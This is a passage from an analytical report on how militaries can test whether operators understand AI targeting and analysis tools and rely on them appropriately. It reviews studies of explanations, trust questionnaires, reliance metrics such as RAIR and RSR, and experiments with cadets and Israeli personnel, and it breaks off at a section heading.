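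That much time is rarely available, and a pause of any length gives an operator time to think, which the real task may not allow. Operators can also learn from the questions what to check. If the evaluators ask about the age of an image at the first pause, the analyst will check the age of every image for the rest of the session. The evaluators should therefore vary the questions and give most weight to her first answer on each topic.

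Finally, the operator can explain the system to an instructor as if briefing her replacement. The instructor asks follow-up questions, such as what the detector would do if the shed had a new roof. Anderson and colleagues marked a written version of this exercise against four basic ideas about the agent, including that it tries to maximise its score and that it attacks enemies and not friends. Each idea was worth 25%, with a little extra credit for subtler points. Two researchers marked the same fifth of the answers and agreed on about 90% of their judgements, so one of them marked the rest. An instructor could write a similar marking scheme for a detector in an afternoon.

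Explaining a system aloud often shows people that they understand it less well than they thought, so the exercise also teaches them. But it favours people who talk well, and a soldier who has memorised the manual may pass without understanding the system. Hoffman and colleagues describe another obstacle, "knowledge shields", which are arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding. If an analyst blames every mistake on a poor image, the instructor should show her a mistake made on a clear one.

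The instructor also has to know the right answers. For a detector, the error record supplies many of them. For a language model that drafts the case for a strike, even the engineers can't say exactly why it wrote a given sentence. The instructor should therefore ask only about things people can check, such as which documents the model received and what kinds of mistakes it has made before. If the operator repeats an explanation that the software displayed, she shows only that she read it, and her account of how the software reached its output is only as accurate as that explanation.

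None of these tests is enough on its own. If there is time for only two, the sorting and pausing tests seem best for an analyst, because together they show whether she knows the system's limits and notices when she has reached one.

### Why the operator's own opinion is poor evidence

Researchers often ask operators whether they understand a system, which takes much less effort than testing them. Participants rate statements such as "From the explanation, I know how the tool works" from 1 to 5. Hoffman and colleagues, who devised a scale of this kind, warn that a person may feel satisfied with an explanation while understanding the system only partly or wrongly.

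A high rating for ease of understanding can be weak evidence that operators understand a system. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) gave 66 seafarers, about half of them captains or officers of the watch, two scenarios in which ships might collide. A simulated assistant recommended what to do and displayed how much speed and rudder had mattered to its decision. Respondents found its output easy to understand, but its recommendations were always correct, so the survey didn't test whether they could recognise a bad one. In written comments, they worried about faulty sensors, jamming and junior officers who would stop thinking for themselves. These comments are better evidence of understanding than the ratings, because they describe ways the assistant could fail.

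*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared what people felt with what they did. In the study, 57 people with some experience of AI checked 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about 6. The researchers included wrong alerts with high confidence scores and right alerts with low ones, so that the scores gave no clue to which alerts were right. One group received no explanations, another had a dashboard of charts, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same evidence as the dashboard.

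People who used the chat rated their own understanding slightly higher than those who used the dashboard (3.78 against 3.68). Yet when the software contradicted a correct judgment they had made about an alert, chat users kept to that judgment only 11% of the time on average, compared with 29% for dashboard users and 57% for people given no explanation. A commander who saw only the self-ratings would not have known about this problem. Holding firm depends on more than understanding, however, and people may have given in simply because the chat was fluent. Both kinds of explanation did improve decisions overall, from 62% correct to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chat.

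The chat was interactive, and its users gave in most often. Letting users question the software is otherwise a reasonable idea, and CREST, a British research centre on security threats, recommends interactive explanations in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls on researchers to base their evaluations on observable behaviour, with questionnaires as a complement. Armed forces should follow the same rule when they certify operators.

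### Do explanations help people foresee failure?

Suppliers often offer on-screen explanations to remedy poor understanding. Evidence from prediction tests mildly supports this approach, with some exceptions.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants who received a new type of explanation predicted an agent's path significantly better than those who received none. They also did better than participants who saw heatmaps or the agent's numerical ratings of its options, but those differences could have been due to chance. The experiment is decent evidence that some explanation is better than none, but only weak evidence about which kind to choose.

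Anderson and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation in their tank game: a map of the agent's attention, and a set of bars showing the points it expected to gain or lose. Only the participants who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. They also reported a disproportionately heavy mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next move worse than every other group. An operator can evidently describe a system better in general and still be worse at predicting its next action.

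Hamid and colleagues found that a helpful display can also mislead. One version of their explanations listed the agent's five best-rated moves from the turn just played, and more than a third of the people who saw it said it was useful. The list was useful while the game continued in the same direction, but it was out of date once the latest move changed the game. In those cases, people who had seen the list picked moves from it significantly more often than people who hadn't. Soldiers could make the same mistake with a target list that was correct before the enemy moved.

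In these experiments, participants predicted what an agent would do next. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether people could identify why a robot had failed. Seventy people recruited online watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. The researchers had tampered with the robot's surroundings in each scenario, for example by moving or blocking an object it needed. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group of 37 also saw generated images of what the robot had predicted it would find at those moments, and they identified the cause significantly more often than the 33 who didn't see the images.

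Showing an analyst an image of what the software expected would be sensible. But the participants knew that the robot had failed and only had to find out why. The analyst has the harder task of suspecting a failure before anyone tells her there has been one.

The project closest to military use is RELAX, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability. The American company Charles River Analytics is developing it under a $1.8 million contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to the company's article *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*. RELAX is meant to explain recommendations from agents that learn by trial and error, and the Air Force wants it for planning and carrying out missions. The company is building a dictionary of concepts that operators already use and linking the agent's internal calculations to them. The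 display is also meant to show which features mattered most to a decision and what the agent predicts will happen next.

The lead researcher, Jeff Druce, described the user studies in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), an article in a trade journal on electronic warfare. His team built scenarios in which an agent performed well in some situations and badly in others. Because the team knew what drove the agent's decisions, they could ask users about it and score their answers. Users who were given explanations had more accurate mental models, were better at using the agent where it worked, and trusted it more. Druce said all three results were statistically significant.

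This is the right design for the question, since it tests whether people know where a system fails and whether they act on that knowledge. The results are harder to judge because the article omits the number of participants, whether they were soldiers, and the size of any effect, and because the company was testing its own product. A small effect can be statistically significant, so an evaluator would need to know whether users went from recognising half of the bad situations to recognising 55% or 90%. The rise in trust is not obviously good either, since the agent did badly in some of the situations.

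Even if an operator's mental model has passed every test, it describes only a particular version of the software. In an experiment reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid world and then compared its behaviour before and after an update. They tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent, even when the update had made it worse. They became significantly better at telling improvement from harm when the researchers showed them situations chosen to highlight differences between the two versions.

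A unit could do the same when its supplier replaces a model. Evaluators would run both versions on the stored test cases, select the cases where the outputs differ, and ask the analyst to predict the new version's output for each. If she keeps predicting the old version's outputs, she needs retraining before she uses the new version.

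## Measuring whether the operator relies on the system to the right degree

An analyst who passes every test of understanding may still approve a wrong label when she is busy, so evaluators have to measure reliance separately. They record her decision before and after she sees the system's advice, and compare both with the correct answer. This takes much more work than a questionnaire about trust, but the questionnaire only measures how much she says she trusts the system.

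### What trust questionnaires leave out

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements that people rate, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) used one that includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time." No detector is correct all the time, so an analyst who understands her detector's weaknesses should give this statement a low rating, which lowers her trust score.

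In Sunny's experiment, 15 people judged loan applications with help from two models, one about 90% accurate and the other deliberately flawed and about 65% accurate. Average trust rose from 2.98 among people who received no explanations to 4.22 among those who could question the system. Sunny reported these ratings but not how often people followed the flawed model, which a lender would want to know. The averages are also very uncertain because the 15 people were spread over four kinds of explanation.

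*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.425) between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Their ratings accounted for just 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice, and a high rate of following advice doesn't show that people follow it when it is right. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions also tended to report relying on the system slightly less. A commander who picked the analysts who reported the most reliance might therefore pass over those most inclined to check the evidence.

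People can rely more on a source they trust less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, yet they used it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." An analyst on a night shift with nobody to ask is in much the same position. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they show that someone may rely on a system simply because it is available.

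Trust can also change while the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, asked people to review a simulated program that detected objects in images. Some participants only marked whether each detection was right, while others also corrected the boxes around the objects. Those who corrected boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. All the groups wrongly thought it was getting worse. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a program that sorted texts by topic, correcting its output had no such effect, and people wrongly thought it was improving. An analyst whose job includes redrawing a detector's boxes may therefore report low trust simply because of that task.

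The 66 seafarers in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* filled in a trust questionnaire twice, once after a simple encounter between ships and once after an ambiguous one in crowded water. Their scores hardly differed, although the second situation was harder to judge.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that trust questionnaires don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. The questionnaires still have some use, because if an analyst's trust in a tool falls sharply the week after an update, her commander should find out why.

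### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard test has three steps for each case:

1. The analyst looks at the evidence without the system's output and commits herself to an answer, such as "launcher" or "no launcher".
2. She sees the system's recommendation.
3. She gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first.

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of procedure. Evaluators need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed anything. If the analyst and the system both say "launcher", she may have followed the system or may have thought the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases from its measures of reliance for this reason. The two standard measures use only cases in which the analyst's first answer or the system's advice was right, but not both.

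Good-advice uptake, which researchers call relative AI reliance (RAIR), is the share of her own errors that she corrected after good advice:

RAIR = (first answer wrong, system right, final answer right) / (all cases with first answer wrong and system right)

Bad-advice resistance, or relative self-reliance (RSR), is the share of her correct answers that she kept despite bad advice:

RSR = (first answer right, system wrong, final answer right) / (all cases with first answer right and system wrong)

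Uptake and resistance both run from 0 to 1 and have to be read together. An operator who always follows the system has an uptake of 1 and a resistance of 0, while one who ignores it has the reverse. An operator who can't tell good advice from bad, and changes her answer at random in 30% of disagreements, will on average have an uptake of 0.3 and a resistance of 0.7. Whatever the percentage, the two figures add up to about 1, so a sum well above 1 is evidence that an operator can tell good advice from bad.

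Researchers introduced these measures in 2023, and not everyone uses the same formulas. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the denominator of RAIR as the number of times people switched to the system's correct answer plus the number of times they kept their own wrong one. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as the original definition. With three or more, an analyst might first say "fuel truck", receive the correct advice "launcher", and settle on "bus". The original definition counts this case against her, but the *Knowing About Knowing* version doesn't clearly cover it. Evaluators who offer more than two answers should decide beforehand how to score such cases.

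### An example with 400 trials

Suppose an analyst judges 400 buildings, each of which either hides a launcher or doesn't. The system is right about 340 of them. Her first answer is right in 75% of cases, whether or not the system is right. She never changes an answer that the system agrees with. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| First answer | System's advice | Final answer | Trials | Use in the measures |
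|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 255 | None |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 68 | Good advice taken |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 17 | Good advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 27 | Bad advice resisted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 18 | Bad advice taken |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | None |

RAIR = 68 / (68 + 17) = 68/85 = 0.80

RSR = 27 / (27 + 18) = 27/45 = 0.60

Final accuracy = (255 + 68 + 27) / 400 = 350/400 = 87.5%

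Together, the analyst and the system did better than either would have alone, since the system would have scored 85% and the analyst 75%. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would have had 340 correct answers. Using her own judgement gained her 27 correct answers by resisting bad advice and lost her 17 by rejecting good advice. If she had resisted bad advice fewer than 17 times, the unit would have got more answers right by accepting everything.

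Simpler measures wouldn't show this. Her agreement fraction, the share of trials in which her final answer matched the system's, was 356 of 400, or 89%. It doesn't distinguish agreement with good advice from agreement with bad advice. Her switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which she changed her answer, was 86 of 130, or 66%. It doesn't show whether those were the answers she should have changed. Of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, eight reported an agreement fraction and eight a switch fraction.

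A resistance of 0.60 also overstates the share of the system's errors that the analyst stopped. The system was wrong 60 times, and she stopped 27 of those errors, or 45%. In 15 of the 60 cases, she had already made the same mistake herself, so the advice only confirmed it. The resistance figure excludes these cases, leaving 18 failures out of 45. Some researchers count them as over-reliance as well, which gives 33 failures out of 60. The first count is better for judging whether the system misled her, but evaluators need the second to estimate how many wrong recommendations reach the legal adviser.

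Even perfect resistance would have stopped only 45 of the 60 errors. If the unit requires analysts to catch 90% of errors, this analyst can't pass just by resisting more often. She also has to get better at recognising launchers without help.

The example generously assumes that the analyst and the system make their mistakes independently. In practice, the same camouflage net may fool both. Suppose her first answer is still right 300 times out of 400, but only 15 of those times are among the system's 60 errors. With the same uptake and resistance as before, she corrects 44 of the 55 errors she made where the system was right, and resists 9 of the 15 pieces of bad advice she received after a right answer. Her final accuracy is (285 + 44 + 9) / 400, or 84.5%, slightly worse than the system's 85%. Evaluators should therefore publish the full table of outcomes along with the two measures.

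### What the test changes and what it can't score

In the test, the analyst studies the building before she sees the system's label, but in service the label is usually already on the screen. Committing to an answer first tends to make people less dependent on the system, and designers sometimes require it for that reason. She may therefore resist the label more in the test than she will in service.

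Evaluators can check this by giving another group the same cases with the recommendation visible from the start, as four of the 22 experiments did in at least part of their work. This group gives no first answer, so evaluators can't calculate uptake or resistance, but they can count how many wrong recommendations it accepts. If people who see the recommendation from the start accept 70% of the wrong ones and people who answer first accept 55%, the unit should plan for 70%, because that test is closer to the job. The test with a first answer is better for finding out why someone makes mistakes.

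A more basic objection is that an operator may have had no way to tell that the advice was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance for lacking a statistical foundation, and separates how often a person follows advice from how well they can distinguish one case from another. Suppose a wrong label looks exactly like a right one, with a clear image, a recent database entry and a high score. An analyst who accepts it has made a sensible decision, but her resistance still falls. If all of the system's errors were like this and it was more accurate than she was, her best policy would be to accept every label, which would give her a resistance of zero.

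Before the test, evaluators should give each wrong recommendation to a few experienced analysts who have plenty of time and know that something may be wrong. If none of them can find the error, evaluators should record it as a system error but leave it out of the score of the analyst being tested. Another sensor may be a better remedy for such an error.

The test also needs a correct answer for each case. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly studied reliance on advice that people can accept or reject, and that text written by a language model often has no single right version. A drafted brief may contain nine accurate sentences and one invented source. Evaluators could score it sentence by sentence, but an analyst can't easily give a "first answer" before the brief has been drafted. Evaluators would instead have to check whether she finds the invented source.

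### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

Only 45 of the 400 trials measured the analyst's resistance. Her score was 27 out of 45, which gives a 95% interval for her true rate of about 0.45 to 0.73. Her uptake is somewhat more certain, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.87, because it came from 85 cases. If the pass mark for resistance was 0.70, she failed, but an analyst whose true rate was exactly 0.70 would score 27 or fewer about one time in ten.

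That interval treats the 45 cases as independent. Evaluators usually get their cases from a few people who each judge many, and one person's answers tend to be alike. Suppose nine analysts shared the trials and supplied five of the 45 cases each. To allow for the resemblance, statisticians divide the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's cases are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for complete resemblance. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, and the 45 cases are worth only 25 independent ones. The interval widens to about 0.41 to 0.77. Testing more analysts would narrow it faster than giving the same nine more cases. And if the unit wants to certify each analyst individually, five cases per person are nowhere near enough.

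The more accurate the system is, the harder it is to measure whether an analyst resists its errors, because she sees fewer of them. If the system is right 98% of the time, 400 ordinary cases contain only 8 errors. The usable errors are those where the analyst's first answer was correct, which leaves 6 if she is right in 75% of cases. If she keeps her answer in 4 of those 6, her score is 0.67, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.90. She would have to judge 3,000 ordinary cases to encounter 45 usable errors, which would take 50 hours at one minute per case.

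Evaluators can make up for the shortage of errors by seeding some, either taken from the error record or newly written. Recorded errors are preferable because invented ones may be easier to spot. For example, a detector is more likely to confuse a launcher with a fuel truck than with a bicycle, so an analyst who catches twenty bicycle errors has shown very little about their ability to catch the errors the detector is likely to make.

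Frequent errors in a test make people more watchful than they will be in service. An analyst who has found three wrong labels in a morning will check the next one closely, but one who hasn't seen an error in two weeks may hardly check. A similar effect occurs in visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Finding a tool is a different task from overruling a machine, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to be more alert to rare software errors.

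Evaluators can reduce the problem by spreading the seeds thinly over several days of an exercise that would take place anyway. They can also test one group with errors in 15% of cases and another with errors in 5%. If resistance is much lower in the second group, it will probably be lower still at 2%. Airports test screeners on the job by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Doing this with live targets would risk a strike on a seeded error, so a targeting unit should use recordings.

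The right degree of reliance also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the analyst in the example keeps her uptake of 0.80 and resistance of 0.60 but moves to the system that is right 98% of the time. In 400 cases she stops about 4 errors and rejects about 20 correct recommendations. Her final accuracy is 94%, four points below what she would get by accepting everything. In supply planning, that would be a good reason to tell her to override the system less. In targeting, stopping four wrong strikes may or may not be worth missing twenty launchers, and the commander has to make that judgement before anyone can say whether she relies on the system too little.

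### Interfaces that change reliance more than trust

Measuring uptake of good advice separately from resistance to bad advice can reveal effects of a screen's design that trust ratings miss. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants used a chat or a dashboard to check alerts about cyberattacks on drones. They trusted the two almost equally (4.23 for the chat, 4.20 for the dashboard). With either one, they changed their answer in 57% of disagreements, and they took good advice about equally often (0.48 with the chat, 0.50 with the dashboard). However, resistance to bad advice was much lower among the chat users.

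The software judged 70% of the alerts in the test correctly, so people could have scored 70% by always agreeing with it. The chat users scored 71%, only one point higher, despite the questions they asked and the answers they received.

In all three groups, uptake and resistance add up to less than 1 (0.92 without explanations, 0.79 with the dashboard and 0.59 with the chat). If the averages are right, people gave up correct answers for bad advice more readily than they gave up wrong answers for good advice. The confidently wrong alerts in the test may partly explain this. But each person saw only six wrong alerts, so the individual figures behind the averages are rough. The published significance test compares all three groups at once, so it doesn't by itself establish that the chat and the dashboard differ.

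An interface can improve uptake while weakening resistance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised uptake compared with explanations that only listed the features behind a recommendation, but lowered resistance compared with no explanation. Both effects were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. The interval runs from 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise in uptake and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall in resistance. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm results when an operator accepts a wrong recommendation.

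*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice that draws on several kinds of data, as a fused military map does. Plain-language explanations slightly raised the overall share of appropriate decisions, by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. However, the explanations didn't help people tell good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting the advice by kind of data made people measurably less likely to override it when it was wrong. This result gives designers a reason to test whether showing an analyst separate radar and camera recommendations makes her more critical before they rely on it.

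Some changes to an interface may hardly affect reliance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot was and how far it tailored its replies to the user. In every version, between 38% and 44% of people switched from approving a proposal to rejecting it after talking to the chatbot. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only belief in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance. People who knew more about AI relied on the chatbot more, so general AI literacy does not guarantee caution.

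Of the attempts to improve reliance in the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven helped, five did harm and six had no clear effect. The methods that helped included making people think before they accept advice and offering a second opinion. Displaying the system's uncertainty, a common suggestion for military screens, made no difference.

Most of these results come from people unlike an analyst in a headquarters. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were members of the public or paid online workers, many of whom had no experience of the task, and seven experiments used a simulated AI system. Hardly any followed people for long enough to see whether they relied on the system more as they got used to it. A trained analyst may be better at resisting bad advice because she knows what a launcher looks like, or worse because she has a queue of work and a commander waiting.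 There are fewer experiments with cadets and soldiers, but they give more direct evidence of which is more likely.

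## What experiments with military personnel show about reliance

Experiments with military participants have produced three results that seem to conflict. American cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of about the same age did. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system than when it came from a human officer. AI labels on a screen had no detectable effect on whether Australian trainee officers fired. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies used different tasks and defined reliance differently.

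### Nine thousand civilians and a curve

The American experiment reuses a task that researchers first gave to the public in 2022. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Each person had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In the real rounds, some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly covered.

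In each real round, participants gave a first answer. In eight rounds out of nine, on average, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right, and they also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. People who know nothing about a technology tend to fear it, they reasoned, while people who know a little overestimate their understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect) and people who know a lot have learned its limits. They scored each participant's familiarity with AI (such as following news about it), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (such as programming), and combined the three into an index of AI background. They then estimated how often people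 at each level changed their answer after AI advice:

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures rise and then fall, as predicted, and the peak for the combined index is near the average person's score.

The experiment does not show that a short course on AI makes soldiers over-reliant. Its percentages count every change of answer after AI advice, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance, not over-reliance. The researchers also didn't teach anyone about AI, but compared people who already differed in their knowledge of it, and perhaps in many other ways. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is little data on the most knowledgeable group.

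They also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better choices about when to change their answer. The share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% at the lowest level of background to nearly 70% at the highest. This suggests that knowing more about AI helps people choose which advice to take.

It is hard to say whether the participants relied on the advice too much or too little. On average they got 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 50%. People that unsure of themselves have good reason to accept advice that differs from their own answer if they are told its source has been extensively tested. The advice differed from their answer in about half of the rounds, but they changed their answer in only 23%, which was too little reliance given what they had been told. However, the researchers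 had made the advice right only about half the time, so it was no better than guessing, and any reliance was too much given its actual accuracy.

People relied on the AI's advice more when they were less able to judge for themselves. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right, and people changed more answers in the harder rounds. The description of the AI's testing mainly influenced people who already trusted AI more than the median participant. If soldiers are similar, good test results may do little to persuade those who distrust AI in general.

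### Cadets and civilians on the same task

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course points. Of these, 236 completed the test. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

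The main comparison includes only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets changed a correct answer to match wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

Both totals include rounds in which the advice was right, so these figures understate the chance that wrong advice will mislead someone. The advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, so the rates for wrong advice alone are about twice as high, at 7.8% for cadets (20 of roughly 258) and 18.0% for civilians (143 of roughly 796). Kahn and colleagues estimated these rates with a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI. They got 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (95% interval 15.0% to 21.3%).

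These figures still include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it, so subtracting them from 1 does not give resistance to bad advice (RSR). Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets had about 199 correct answers that wrong advice could have changed, and civilians about 414. Resistance would be about 0.90 for cadets and 0.65 for civilians. The cadets' figure is probably a little too high, because practice had no time limit, but the gap is large.

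### When keeping a correct answer counts as aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't help them accept good advice. The counts probably support neither conclusion, because they seem to include rounds in which there was nothing to reject.

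The researchers write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that was right at random, the AI would contradict about half of all first answers, however good the participants were. The number of easier rounds with AI advice should have been about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for cadets, and 702 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 1,560 for civilians

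because each person had five easier rounds and four of the nine experimental conditions were AI advice that was right or wrong in equal measure, plus a description of its testing. Removing the rounds in which the AI agreed would leave about 262 and 780. The published totals are 516 and 1,592, so they match the number of rounds before any such removal.

If a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, receives the correct advice "friendly" and keeps her answer, the analysis apparently counts her as having rejected correct advice. A cadet who was always right would therefore have an "aversion" rate of about 50%, as would one who stubbornly kept her wrong answers.

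The similar percentages may reflect different behaviour, since cadets were much better in practice and so probably had fewer mistakes to correct. To measure how well they take good advice, the researchers would have to calculate good-advice uptake (RAIR). The West Point data are decent evidence that cadets resist bad advice better than the civilians did, but until someone publishes that figure, they offer almost no evidence about aversion.

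### Why the cadets may have done better

West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and of making decisions in war. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training protected the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets weren't assigned to West Point at random, and the academy selects them carefully before training them.

Their own model offers little support for AI lessons as the explanation. Neither AI background nor beliefs about AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the model took account of which group a person belonged to. If lessons about AI made the difference, one would expect the participants who knew most about it to make fewer mistakes. (The model looks only for a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a curve like the one in the earlier survey.)

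The three years between the samples matter too. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and by 2025 many students had seen a chatbot invent a fact. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. They are right about the aircraft, but the experiment also depends on how much people believe an AI, which may well have changed. Among the civilians of 2022, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets of 2025 they were outnumbered by 7 points. Testing American university students in 2025 would have helped to separate the effect of the academy from that of the date.

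The civilians may also have made less effort. In the practice rounds they had clear pictures, unlimited time and feedback after every answer, yet they did hardly better than chance. Some were probably clicking through the survey. Someone who clicks at random changes many answers, and the analysis can't separate those changes from automation bias. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a poor measure of skill or effort. It doesn't adjust for nationality, although the cadets were at an American academy and the civilians came from nine countries.

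The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. (A summary table in the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages.) Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-placed trust, but the advice was right equally often whatever the description, so the cadets gained nothing by believing it. Relying more on a system with a better test record is sensible if the record is accurate, but an officer who does so will do badly if a supplier has exaggerated it.

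The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds when the adviser was an AI and 6.1% when it was a human, so the type of adviser made almost no difference. Researchers in Israel, however, found a preference for human advisers.

### Israeli personnel and AI-recommended strikes

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, is by far the largest of the three military studies. Schneier (2026) reproduces its abstract in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in real targeting and tested its effect in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

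*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), an essay by Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, describes the aversion to AI found in a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. More detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias, and says that readers should treat a single study with caution.

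The outcome measured was therefore willingness to approve strikes. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions a correct answer for each target, or a score for how often people approved the right strikes and refused the wrong ones. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the original plan by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, has the same emphasis. It proposed an experimental survey to test whether personnel would defer more to AI-generated intelligence or to human assessments.

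A comparison with human officers can reveal a preference, but it can't show whether the preference is a mistake. Suppose officers see 100 proposed strikes, 40 of which they should approve. They approve 70 when the information comes from a human and 60 when it comes from an AI. In the study, their greater reluctance to follow the AI would count as aversion. But they also approve at least 20 strikes on the AI's information that they should have refused, which is the kind of error that worries people about automation bias.

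Reluctance to follow the AI would also be justified if the AI made more mistakes than the human officers. The study is strong evidence that military personnel do not automatically defer to a computer, but much weaker evidence that they reject good advice.

The second Israeli experiment does not show whether explanations helped officers judge strikes better. A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes the added material as three points of source data for each strike. Such data might help an officer notice that a recommendation rests on a single old report, but it might also make every recommendation look well supported. That impression would also raise approvals of AI-recommended strikes and close the gap between AI and human sources. In the drone-alert experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, explanations improved decisions overall but made people quicker to abandon correct judgements.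 Before an army adds explanations to a targeting screen because of the Israeli result, it should find out whether they raise approvals of wrong targets as well as right ones.

Another reader wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and cited reports, mentioned in the article, that operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. The study can't rule out such a difference, because someone answering a survey at leisure may weigh a strike more carefully than they would in the middle of a campaign.

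### Australian trainee officers and labels on a video

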